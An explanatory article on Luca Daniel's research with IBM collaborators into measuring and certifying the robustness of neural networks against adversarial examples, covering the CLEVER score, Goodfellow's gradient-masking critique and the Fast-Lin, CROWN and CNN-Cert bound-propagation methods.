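# Luca Daniel on certifying the robustness of neural networks

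## Who Luca Daniel is and what his group set out to prove

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Luca Daniel, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), works on measuring how large a change must be to have this effect. Since 2018, his group and its collaborators, many of them at IBM, have published methods for estimating that size and for proving that no change below a given size will alter the answer. Daniel came to the subject after about twenty years of work on simulating electronic circuits.

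Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in image classifiers in 2013. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that others had since found them in speech recognition, image captioning, malware detection and reading comprehension. Some attacks work even when the attacker knows nothing about the network's internal structure. Researchers quickly proposed defences, but many failed against more advanced attacks. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), likewise notes that attackers can usually adapt to and break defences supported only by experiments.

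An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists. Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research, one of Daniel's main collaborators, made this point on a slide in IBM Research's *How CLEVER is your neural network*: "No guarantee on unseen threats and future attacks". Chen's alternative was verification, which uses no attacks.

### Distances, attacks and certificates

A toy neural network classifies images with two pixels, whose brightnesses are x₁ and x₂. It computes a score of 3x₁ for "cat" and 1 + x₂ for "dog". For the image (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.8 and 1.4, so the network answers "cat". The margin, which is the chosen class's score minus a rival's, is 0.4.

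How far the image is from a wrong answer depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all pixels, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. An ℓp ball of radius ε around an image x₀ is the set of all images x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε. For the ℓ∞ norm, this is every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε.

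The most damaging change to the toy image darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. If both move by ε, the margin falls by 3ε + ε = 4ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.1. The two scores then tie at 1.5, and any further change in the same direction makes the answer "dog". The minimum distortion, the size of the smallest change that alters the answer, is therefore 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. A robustness figure means very little without its norm, because the minimum distortion for this same image is about 0.126 in the ℓ2 norm (0.4 divided by √10) and about 0.133 in the ℓ1 norm, where the most efficient attack changes only the first pixel.

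Now suppose an attacker brightens only the second pixel and stops after adding 0.3. The "dog" score rises to 1.7, still short of 1.8, so the attack fails, although adversarial examples exist at about a third of that distance. A second attacker moves both pixels by 0.15 and reaches (0.45, 0.55), where the "dog" score is higher, 1.55 to 1.35. This proves that the minimum distortion is at most 0.15. Any successful attack gives an upper bound of this kind, and one that succeeds with a smaller distortion lowers the bound.

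A certificate gives a lower bound on the minimum distortion. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.08, the first pixel cannot fall below 0.52 and the second cannot rise above 0.48, so the "cat" score is at least 1.56 and the "dog" score is at most 1.48. The margin therefore stays positive for every image in the ball, including those nobody has tried. The certified radius is 0.08, and because the proof is sound, it cannot exceed the true minimum distortion of 0.1. Together, the certificate and the successful attack place the minimum distortion between 0.08 and 0.15. A certificate for a radius of zero would also be true, but it would be useless.

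An IBM Research article on one of the joint projects, *Certifying attack resistance of convolutional neural networks* (2019), compares such a number to the water-resistance rating of a watch. The comparison conveys the idea of a guaranteed limit but overstates what the number covers, because a watch has one rating, while each input, such as a photograph, needs its own certificate.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact value

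The toy example took one line of arithmetic because both scores are linear, but real networks are nonlinear. Many of them use the ReLU activation function, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so each neuron's response has a bend at zero. Within a given ball, some neurons always receive a positive input and others always a negative one, and these are easy to handle because each behaves like a straight line. Each neuron whose input can take either sign splits the problem into two cases. Twenty such neurons can produce about a million combinations, and three hundred can produce more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

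Exact methods are designed to avoid checking all the combinations. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, splits a neuron into its two cases only when the calculation requires it. Other researchers write the state of each neuron as a variable that is either 0 or 1 and use an optimisation program to solve the whole problem. A tool that can decide whether a ball of radius R contains an adversarial example can be used to approximate the minimum distortion by repeatedly halving the interval for R. Weng and colleagues report that this took a few hours for a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons, five inputs and five outputs. They judged Reluplex infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits.

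Faster computers will not remove the obstacle, because verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues proved. Nobody knows an algorithm for any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and an algorithm like that for one of them could be used to solve them all efficiently. Most computer scientists expect that none exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP.

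Guaranteeing a close approximation efficiently is also hard. Let r₀ be the minimum distortion and r the radius that a program certifies, so that the ratio r₀/r measures how pessimistic the program is. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for distances in the ℓ1 norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. When n is 10,000, ln n is about 9.2. Their proof translates a classic hard problem, covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible, into a question about a network's robustness.

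This theorem covers only one norm and the worst network anyone could construct, so a fast method might still do well on the networks that people actually train. The group's stated aim in the paper was to find such a method, which would compute a proven lower bound on the minimum distortion, well above zero and reasonably close to the true value, in a reasonable amount of time. The group's Fast-Lin algorithm and its successor CROWN compute such bounds. Its earlier CLEVER score estimates the minimum distortion without a proof.

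### From circuits to neural networks

Luca Daniel wrote his first degree thesis, at the University of Padua in 1996, on tiny inductors for power converters, according to the publication list on his MIT page, *Luca Daniel*. He then earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and won thesis prizes from two Berkeley departments and the Association for Computing Machinery, according to MIT Research Laboratory of Electronics' *Luca Daniel*. Most of his work since has been on numerical simulation, using programs that solve the equations for the electromagnetic fields around a chip's wiring or inside a magnetic resonance scanner. A large part of it is model order reduction, which replaces a very large system of equations with a small one that behaves almost identically. The 2010 press release *IEEE Council on EDA to Honor MIT's Luca Daniel With Early Career Award* lists field analysis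 and model reduction among the grounds for the award. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, also made him a Fellow for contributions to the modelling and simulation of electronic systems (IEEE, 2022).

Much of this older work concerns guarantees. A reduced model can match the original circuit closely and still misbehave once an engineer connects it to something else, for instance by producing more energy than it receives. Daniel and his co-authors therefore built reductions that provably avoid such faults. Several of the papers, the earliest from 2002, have "guaranteed" in their titles, and a 2010 paper on analog circuits has "robustness certification" in its title. Daniel also worked on uncertainty quantification, the study of how random variation in manufacturing affects the performance of a finished chip. Tsui-Wei Weng, later the first author of the CLEVER paper, wrote on this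 with him in 2016 and 2017. This background makes the move to neural networks less surprising, because studying how a classifier behaves when its input pixels change resembles studying how a chip behaves when its dimensions vary within their tolerances. The connection is an inference from the MIT publication list, which does not explain the move.

Neural network robustness has remained one of Daniel's several interests. MIT Microsystems Technology Laboratories' *Faculty Profiles* (2024) lists it last of three current applications, after magnetic resonance imaging and electrical power distribution. One of the ten recent papers in his entry has "robustness" in its title, and it is about large language models.

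### Who did the work

Daniel shares credit for the methods with several collaborators. Weng, then at MIT, is the first author of the paper that introduced the CLEVER score, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Weng and Huan Zhang, then at the University of California, Davis, share first authorship of the Fast-Lin paper, with a note that they contributed equally. Zhang is listed first and Weng second on CROWN, and Chen's slides mark both names with asterisks there as well. Daniel is the last author of all three papers, a position that in this field customarily goes to a senior researcher who supervised the work. Cho-Jui Hsieh, also at Davis in 2018, is a co-author of all three, and Chen of two.

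Students led much of what came next. In 2018–2019, Daniel supervised Akhilan Boopathy, then an MIT undergraduate, in a year-long research project on the robustness of neural networks, according to MIT SuperUROP's *Akhilan Boopathy*. Boopathy became first author of CNN-Cert, which extended the group's proofs to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images; Daniel was again last author. Jeet Mohapatra, whom Daniel supervised with the MIT computer scientist Tommi Jaakkola, was first author of papers on certificates for changes such as rotation and colour shift, and on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input. Ching-Yun Ko, another doctoral student, led the paper on language models.

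Much of this collaboration took place through the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which MIT and IBM run jointly. The CLEVER paper appears on the lab's website, and IBM has described several of the later projects as joint work with MIT.

### What Daniel has said about guarantees

Daniel has said little publicly on the subject. His MIT page groups the 2018 papers under the heading "Quantification of the Lack of Robustness in Deep Neural Networks", which is more sober than "certification" and perhaps more accurate. It suggests that he takes the fragility of networks as given and wants to measure it, though a heading is thin evidence of his views.

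On 20 November 2018 he spoke at an MIT symposium on reliable and interpretable deep learning. The programme, MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Robust, Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2018), lists a twenty-minute talk by him under the main title of the CLEVER paper, but links to no slides for it. The surviving account is by another speaker, the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry, in MIT News' *3Q*. Madry said Daniel was looking for a measure of how well a deep learning system holds up "in key situations". Madry added that because these systems' decisions have major consequences, their users must be able to measure how reliable each output is. That fits a method that gives a separate number for every input, but the words are Madry's, and Daniel may not have made this argument himself. Madry also said a theme of all the talks was that building guarantees into a system involves a trade-off.

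The jointly written papers take firmer positions. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng, Daniel and six co-authors call adversarial examples a huge threat to the use of neural networks in security cameras, self-driving cars and aircraft control. They object that published defences seldom come with theoretical results, so nobody can be sure the defences reliably help. This is the closest thing on record to a statement by Daniel about networks in use.

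Some of his collaborators have gone further. Boopathy warns in his project abstract that vulnerable networks could cause fatal accidents or unfair discrimination. In *Preparing deep learning for the real world*, IBM Research argues that developers should treat AI models as manufacturers treat cars, with collision tests, safety certification and standard warranties. IBM cites CLEVER and CNN-Cert as steps in that direction, but Daniel does not appear to have endorsed the proposal. He seems to have said nothing in public about AI alignment or the regulation of AI in general.

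## The CLEVER score: estimating robustness by sampling

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates how far an input is from being misclassified, without running an attack. Weng and colleagues introduced it in 2018. It combines a proven bound with a statistical estimate of the one quantity in that bound that is hard to compute.

### From slope to distance

Let g be the margin between the network's answer for an image and one rival class. Let L be the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image. A change of size d lowers the margin by at most L × d, so the margin stays positive as long as d is smaller than g/L. Because L applies only within the ball, the bound is min(g/L, R). The smallest of these bounds across all rival classes covers every wrong answer.

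L is the largest norm of the margin's gradient in the ball. The gradient lists the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel. If distances are measured in the ℓp norm, the gradient is measured in the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ2 goes with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with ℓ1. In the two-pixel network of the previous section, the gradient is (3, −1) everywhere, so its ℓ1 norm is 4 and its ℓ2 norm is √10. Dividing a margin of 0.4 by these norms gives bounds of 0.1 for ℓ∞ distance and 0.126 for ℓ2 distance, which equal the minimum distortions. In a nonlinear network the bound is usually lower than the minimum distortion, because the margin seldom falls at its steepest rate all the way to the nearest misclassified input.

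Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had derived a bound of this kind in 2017 for classifiers without sharp bends. Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks. A straight line between two images crosses only finitely many bends in such a network, so the argument holds on each piece of the line.

The proof assumes that L is correct. Suppose the margin is 2 and someone estimates L as 4, which gives a score of 0.5. If the true L is 10, the theorem guarantees robustness only up to a distance of 0.2, and an adversarial example may exist at 0.3. Underestimating L is dangerous because it makes the score too high.

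### Estimating the steepest slope

Computing the gradient at one point is fast, but searching a whole ball for the largest gradient is slow because images have many inputs. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784, and one from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528. The maximum can be estimated by the largest gradient norm in a random sample, but this estimate can never exceed the true maximum and is usually below it.

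Weng and colleagues try to correct the shortfall with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Imagine drawing 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, keeping the largest, and repeating this many times. The maxima pile up just below 1, and the shape of the pile reveals where the limit is, even though no draw reaches it. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem makes this idea general. If the maximum of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, settles into a limiting distribution that still has some spread, that distribution must belong to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Gradient norms in the ball cannot exceed L, so the authors chose that family, in which the probability that a maximum is at most y is

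exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here b sets the spread, c sets the shape, and a is the end point, which serves as the estimate of L. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball around the image.
2. Compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point.
3. Keep the largest norm.
4. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and read off its end point as L.
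6. Divide the margin by L, and cap the result at R, which was 5 in the experiments.

Each score therefore used 512,000 gradients. For Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, a batch took 8.9 seconds on a single graphics card, so all 500 would take about 74 minutes. Using only 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score.

They also tested the fit of the reverse Weibull distribution, and for ten of their eleven networks a standard goodness-of-fit test found no significant mismatch on at least 98% of images. This is evidence that the curve describes the maxima they collected, but the end point is an extrapolation beyond those maxima. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network does not meet the theorem's condition. Its gradient takes only finitely many values, so with enough samples every batch maximum would be the same number, and the limit would have no spread. The sampling also almost never tests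 points close to the photograph. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and the chance that a uniformly drawn point lies more than 0.1% of the radius below the surface of an ℓ2 ball is about 1 in 10⁶⁵. With R = 5, practically every sample is at a distance of about 5 from the photograph, while the stronger of the paper's two attacks needed an average change of less than 1 on each ImageNet network.

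### How the scores compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues computed scores for four networks trained on MNIST, four trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), and three trained on ImageNet. They ran two attacks on the same images. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, the stronger of the two in the ℓ2 norm, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Every attack succeeded, so a valid lower bound can be no larger than the change that each attack found.

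On many images the score behaved as intended. The CLEVER code page, now hosted by IBM, gives the example of a photograph of a bustard classified by ResNet-50. The ℓ2 score was 0.132 for the runner-up class, ptarmigan, and 0.612 for "pay-phone", while the CW attack needed changes of 0.160 and 0.820. Both scores were a little below the attack's figures and correctly showed that ptarmigan was the much easier target. An older way of estimating L, which measures slopes between pairs of points, did far worse. On an MNIST network it gave an average bound of 9.6, although the attack needed only 2.0.

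The averages in the CLEVER paper are more mixed. The table gives ℓ2 distances for a randomly chosen wrong class and for the runner-up class.

| Network | CW attack, random class | CLEVER, random class | CW attack, runner-up | CLEVER, runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.595 | 0.466 | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.647 | 0.299 | 0.212 | 0.134 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 0.603 | 0.439 | 0.190 | 0.144 |
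| Convolutional network (MNIST) | 2.005 | 1.227 | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| Same design with bounded ReLU (MNIST) | 1.923 | 2.565 | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| One hidden layer (CIFAR-10) | 0.673 | 0.597 | 0.262 | 0.599 |

For Inception-v3 the average score was below the average attack distance, but the ℓ2 score exceeded the size of the change found by the CW attack on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet the figure was at most 4%, and in the ℓ∞ norm it was zero for all three networks. The authors note that the excess on Inception-v3 was fairly small, but every such case is a proven error, because the attack found an adversarial example closer than the supposed lower bound. The true error rate may be higher, since a better attack could expose more errors.

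CLEVER and the CW attack disagree more on the bounded ReLU network. A bounded ReLU stops rising above a set ceiling, and its inventors proposed it as a defence. On MNIST it more than doubled the average CLEVER score for random classes, from 1.227 to 2.565, but the CW attack needed slightly less change than before. Choosing between the two networks by CLEVER score would therefore favour the bounded ReLU, even though the attack results showed no improvement.

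### Goodfellow's objection

In April 2018 Ian Goodfellow, a Google Brain researcher known for early work on adversarial examples, published a short critique, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He wrote that attacks give only upper bounds on the minimum distortion, while security requires a lower bound. CLEVER was meant to supply one, but Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

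Goodfellow's counterexample uses gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without making the network any harder to fool. He puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each input up to the nearest of 255 levels per unit. The network's answers barely change, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER's theory does not allow jumps, so he replaces each one with a very steep, narrow ramp. The function then satisfies the theory's conditions, but random samples will still almost never land on a ramp.

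A model with a single input, a margin of 2 and a slope of 4 everywhere changes its answer at a distance of 0.5. If the staircase is added, with ramps that occupy one billionth of each step, the chance that at least one of 512,000 samples hits a ramp is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^512,000, or about 1 in 2,000. Otherwise every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimate of L is zero and the score rises to its cap of 5, although the real minimum distortion is still about 0.5. The true L is now 4 billion, which gives a valid but useless bound of 0.0000000005.

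The ramps would have to be narrower for a photograph, because each of its 150,528 inputs has its own staircase, and a full run would hit ramps of the same width about 77 times. In theory, a designer can make the ramps as narrow as needed.

Goodfellow also argued that the theory can never strictly apply on a computer. Computers round numbers to a finite number of digits, so every function they compute is either constant or moves in small jumps. He warned that in practice a sigmoid unit, whose output flattens at both ends, can saturate until the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The network would then look extremely robust. The method does not detect this, so a user cannot tell whether a high score means that the network is robust or that the estimate failed.

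This worry was plausible in 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the same conference as the CLEVER paper and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Gradient masking may also explain the bounded ReLU result, since that activation function is flat above its ceiling as well as below zero, but this is a guess.

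### The authors' reply

On the code page the authors called Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable". They answered more fully that autumn in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), with Daniel again as last author. They describe CLEVER as a white-box tool, meant for designers who can see every part of the network. These designers can compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the rules of calculus to the network's formulas, so the staircase steps that rounding creates in the output do not appear in the gradients. The margin is also taken from the logits, the raw scores before the final function converts them to probabilities, so saturation in that function does not distort the result.

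For masked inputs, they used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues. The program applies the staircase when it computes the network's answer, but it computes the gradient as if the staircase left the input unchanged, which is nearly true. This recovers the gradient of the network behind the staircase.

They tried this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. One cut each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For random target classes, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 without a transformation, 0.262 with reduced colour and 0.278 with JPEG. Across all target classes, the transformations lowered the score by 19% to 28%, and every average stayed below that of the CW attack, so the masking no longer inflated the score.

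The same paper introduced a second-order version of CLEVER for networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It computes the gradient norm b exactly at the image and samples only the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. If a is the largest curvature in the ball, the bound is (−b + √(b² + 2ag))/a, again capped at R. With g = 2, b = 4 and a = 12, the formula gives 0.33. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this version gave a higher score than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. Because a is still estimated by sampling, the score is still not a guarantee.

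The reply deals well with transformations that the user knows about. It also answers the broadest form of the rounding argument, though hidden units can still saturate when the user reads the logits. But Goodfellow had already conceded that someone who knows about a staircase can remove it and may then get reasonable estimates. He was objecting to masking that nobody has noticed, and BPDA cannot help there because the user has to know which component to replace. The reply therefore goes too far in concluding that its results "remedy the concerns". Proving an upper limit on L would remove the problem, and the group had by then published a method for doing this, Fast-Lip. Sampling methods can provide guarantees, as randomized smoothing later showed, but CLEVER provides none.

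### Later checks and current use

Other researchers have since compared CLEVER's estimates of L with exact or proven values. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the estimates were typically only about 1% too low. In one series of measurements during a network's training, however, CLEVER put L at about 127 at one point and below 4 at every other. The proven method showed that the outlier was wrong. This error would have made the score too low, and nobody could have detected it without the proven method. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, found that the errors of the estimation methods they compared, including CLEVER, grew as training went on. They judged such methods too unreliable for general claims about how training affects L.

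CLEVER is still in use, helped by its early inclusion in a free software library, the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe CLEVER as scalable and often tight, but without formal certificates. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) adapted it to predict how much computing an attack on a pedestrian detector will need. They state that their score is not a certified radius.

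Some recent papers use the name CLEVER for other quantities. In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the gradient norm itself as the CLEVER score, so a higher score means a *less* robust network. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) list CLEVER among "certified robustness metrics", but they compute the average distance between data samples of the same class, using a formula that does not involve the network.

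## Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert: proving robustness with linear bounds

CLEVER can fail because its random samples may miss the place where the margin falls fastest. Fast-Lin avoids sampling by enclosing each neuron's activation function between straight lines. This gives a linear function that never exceeds the margin in the ball. The minimum of a linear function is easy to find, and if that minimum is positive, no input in the ball can change the answer. Researchers call this approach bound propagation.

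### How Fast-Lin works

Suppose a network has one input x and a margin of 0.5 + ReLU(x − 1), and someone wants a certificate for the input x = 0. The ReLU term is never negative, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and the answer never changes. A perfect method would certify every radius. At a radius of ε = 2, Fast-Lin proceeds as follows:

1. Find a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each neuron's input. Here x lies between −2 and 2, so x − 1 lies between l = −3 and u = 1.
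2. Sort the neurons. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on and passes its input through unchanged. If u is at most zero, it is always off and outputs zero. Otherwise it is uncertain, as in this example.
3. Enclose each uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). If y is the neuron's input, the lower line is uy/(u − l) and the upper line is u(y − l)/(u − l). Here the slope is 1/4 and the lower line is y/4.
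4. Carry the lines back to the input. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line wherever a neuron's output has a positive weight and the upper line wherever the weight is negative. Every layer is then linear, so the layers multiply together into one linear function of the input. Here that function is 0.5 + (x − 1)/4.
5. Minimise this function over the ball. In an ℓp ball of radius ε, a linear function with coefficients a falls at most ε‖a‖q below its value at the centre, with the same pairing of p and q as in CLEVER. Here the minimum is 0.25 − 2 × 1/4 = −0.25, so the certificate fails.
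6. Repeat with other radii, halving the search interval each time, to find the largest one that passes.

In a deeper network, Fast-Lin finds l and u one layer at a time. It treats each layer as the output of a smaller network and applies the same procedure.

This example can be solved for every radius ε. Up to ε = 1, the neuron is always off and the bound is 0.5. Beyond that, l = −1 − ε and u = ε − 1, so the bound becomes 0.5 − (ε² − 1)/(2ε). This is positive only when ε² − ε − 1 < 0, so ε must be below (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. Fast-Lin can't certify a larger radius because its lower line dips below zero, although the ReLU's output is never negative.

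Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed. With parallel lines, the upper and lower bounds share their coefficients, so the program computes one set instead of two. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same layer-by-layer calculation differently, in work on training robust networks. They wrote the problem as a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and derived bounds from its dual, a companion problem in which every valid solution gives a safe bound. Weng and colleagues describe the match as a coincidence.

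Their second algorithm, Fast-Lip, uses the limits l and u to prove an upper limit on the local Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER only estimates. It does this by assuming the worst combination of uncertain neurons for each component of the gradient. Dividing the margin by this upper limit gives a real certificate, but usually a smaller one than Fast-Lin's in deep networks.

### What CROWN changed

In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) dropped the requirement that the two lines be parallel. For an uncertain ReLU, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. CROWN sets the slope to 0 if u is smaller than |l| and to 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

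In the example, u = ε − 1 is always smaller than |l| = ε + 1, so the lower line is flat at zero. The bound on the margin is then 0.5 at every radius, so CROWN certifies every radius.

Minimising the area does not always give the largest certificate. If the margin is 0.5 + ReLU(x + 0.5), the answer again never changes, but u is now larger than |l|, so CROWN chooses a slope of 1. The lower bound on the margin is then 1 − ε, so CROWN certifies only radii below 1. Fast-Lin certifies radii up to about 1.207, and a flat line would certify every radius.

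CROWN also handles curved activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid, which bend upwards below zero and downwards above it. If a neuron's input is always positive, the line joining the curve's two end points lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. If the input is always negative, the reverse is true. If the input can take either sign, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve at or above zero, while the lower line starts at the right end point and touches it at or below zero. CROWN finds these points of contact with a short numerical search.

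With m layers of n neurons each, the running time grows in proportion to m²n³. This is expensive but still polynomial.

### How close the certificates come

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with two layers of 20 neurons, small enough for Reluplex to solve exactly. For randomly chosen wrong classes, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.0309 in the ℓ∞ norm. The exact minimum distortion was 0.0777, or 2.5 times as large, but Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

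For larger networks the only available comparison is with attacks. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images, again with random target classes.

| Network | Fast-Lin | Best attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.129 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.148 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.130 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
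| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

Most of the gap seems to come from loose certificates rather than weak attacks. On the tiny two-layer network, the attack needed 0.0806, only 4% more than the exact value. The vertical distance between Fast-Lin's two lines is u|l|/(u + |l|), which grows as l and u move apart. Loose limits in one layer produce looser limits in the next, so the error builds up with depth.

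CROWN narrows the gap a little. On the four-layer MNIST and seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks, its certified radii were 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and it took roughly twice as long. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169, still about a thirteenth of the attack distance. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039, so a radius of 0.00169 covers no 8-bit image other than the original.

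The certificates can still show that a defence works. Weng and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to a three-layer MNIST network after adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples as training data. The average certified radius rose from 0.022 to 0.173. The attack needed an average of 0.148 to fool the undefended network, so the defence provably made the network harder to fool on average. Another defence, defensive distillation, raised the certified radius to only 0.038, which is far below 0.148 and so does not show whether distillation helped.

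### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Fast-Lin and CROWN were written for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Convolutional networks instead slide a small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. A convolutional layer can be rewritten as a fully connected one, but then nearly all the weights are zero, and the program wastes time multiplying by zeros.

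Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019) avoid this conversion in *CNN-Cert*. They show that the linear bounds on a convolutional layer themselves have the form of a convolution, so the program needs only a small patch of coefficients for each position as it carries the bounds back towards the input. The patch widens with every layer. For an image r pixels wide and m layers of k-by-k filters, the theoretical amount of computation falls by a factor of about (r/(mk))⁴ compared with the fully connected version, so the reduction shrinks as the patch approaches the size of the image.

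CNN-Cert's abstract reports speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin and 11 times over CROWN. In the main table of running times, CNN-Cert was 3.4 to 10.5 times faster than the original Fast-Lin, but only 1.4 to 5.2 times faster than a version that Boopathy and colleagues had rewritten to skip the zeros. The second comparison is a fairer test of CNN-Cert's method, since the rewrite removed the most obvious waste from Fast-Lin. Most of these averages are over only ten images.

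CNN-Cert also covers other common components, including max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region. One result shows that certificates can be misleading when used to compare designs. An MNIST network had a smaller average certified ℓ∞ radius with pooling (0.0120) than without it (0.0273), yet the attack needed a larger change to fool the network with pooling (0.171 against 0.124). The smaller certificate may only mean that linear bounds fit max-pooling badly. Boopathy and colleagues suggest that CNN-Cert could help engineers search for more robust designs, but an engineer relying on these certified radii would remove the pooling.

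Larger networks remained difficult to certify. On a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image and certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0003.

In 2019 Ching-Yun Ko, Daniel and colleagues introduced POPQORN, an extension of the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Some recurrent networks multiply the outputs of two activation functions, so POPQORN encloses these products between planes instead of lines.

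### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines can improve the bounds only up to a limit, which Hadi Salman and colleagues, including Zhang and Hsieh but not Daniel, described in 2019 in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that covers every case of the original, so any guarantee it gives holds for the original but may be weaker than necessary. For a single uncertain ReLU, the tightest convex relaxation is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU itself and above by the line joining its end points.

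Salman and colleagues proved that Fast-Lin, CROWN, Wong and Kolter's method and several others all fit within one framework, which relaxes each neuron separately. None of these methods can beat the best solution in that framework. To find out how good that solution is, they spent more than 22 years of processor time solving the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between the fast certificates and the attacks.

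There was already a hint of this limit in Weng and colleagues' results on a tiny network. Solving the linear programs in full raised the ℓ∞ certificate only from 0.0309 to 0.0319, while the exact value was 0.0777. The gain was much larger in the ℓ2 norm, from 0.628 to 0.918, so the limit is not equally severe in every case.

A two-neuron example shows where the loss comes from. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), and the margin is 0.5 plus the first neuron's output minus the second's. The two outputs are always equal, so the true margin is 0.5. But when x can range from −ε to ε, the triangle allows a neuron to output anything from 0 to ε/2 at x = 0. Each neuron has its own triangle, so the relaxed problem allows the first neuron to output 0 while the second outputs ε/2. This lowers the bound to 0.5 − ε/2, and the certificate fails at ε = 1 for any choice of lines.

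The barrier does not apply to methods that consider several neurons jointly or split the problem into cases. In the two-neuron example, treating positive and negative x separately makes both neurons linear in each case, so the bound is exactly 0.5.

### Optimised slopes and split cases

The most successful successors to CROWN improve the lines and then split the problem into cases. Daniel contributed to the first step as last author of Fastened CROWN (2020), which replaced CROWN's fixed rule for choosing lines with a numerical search for better ones.

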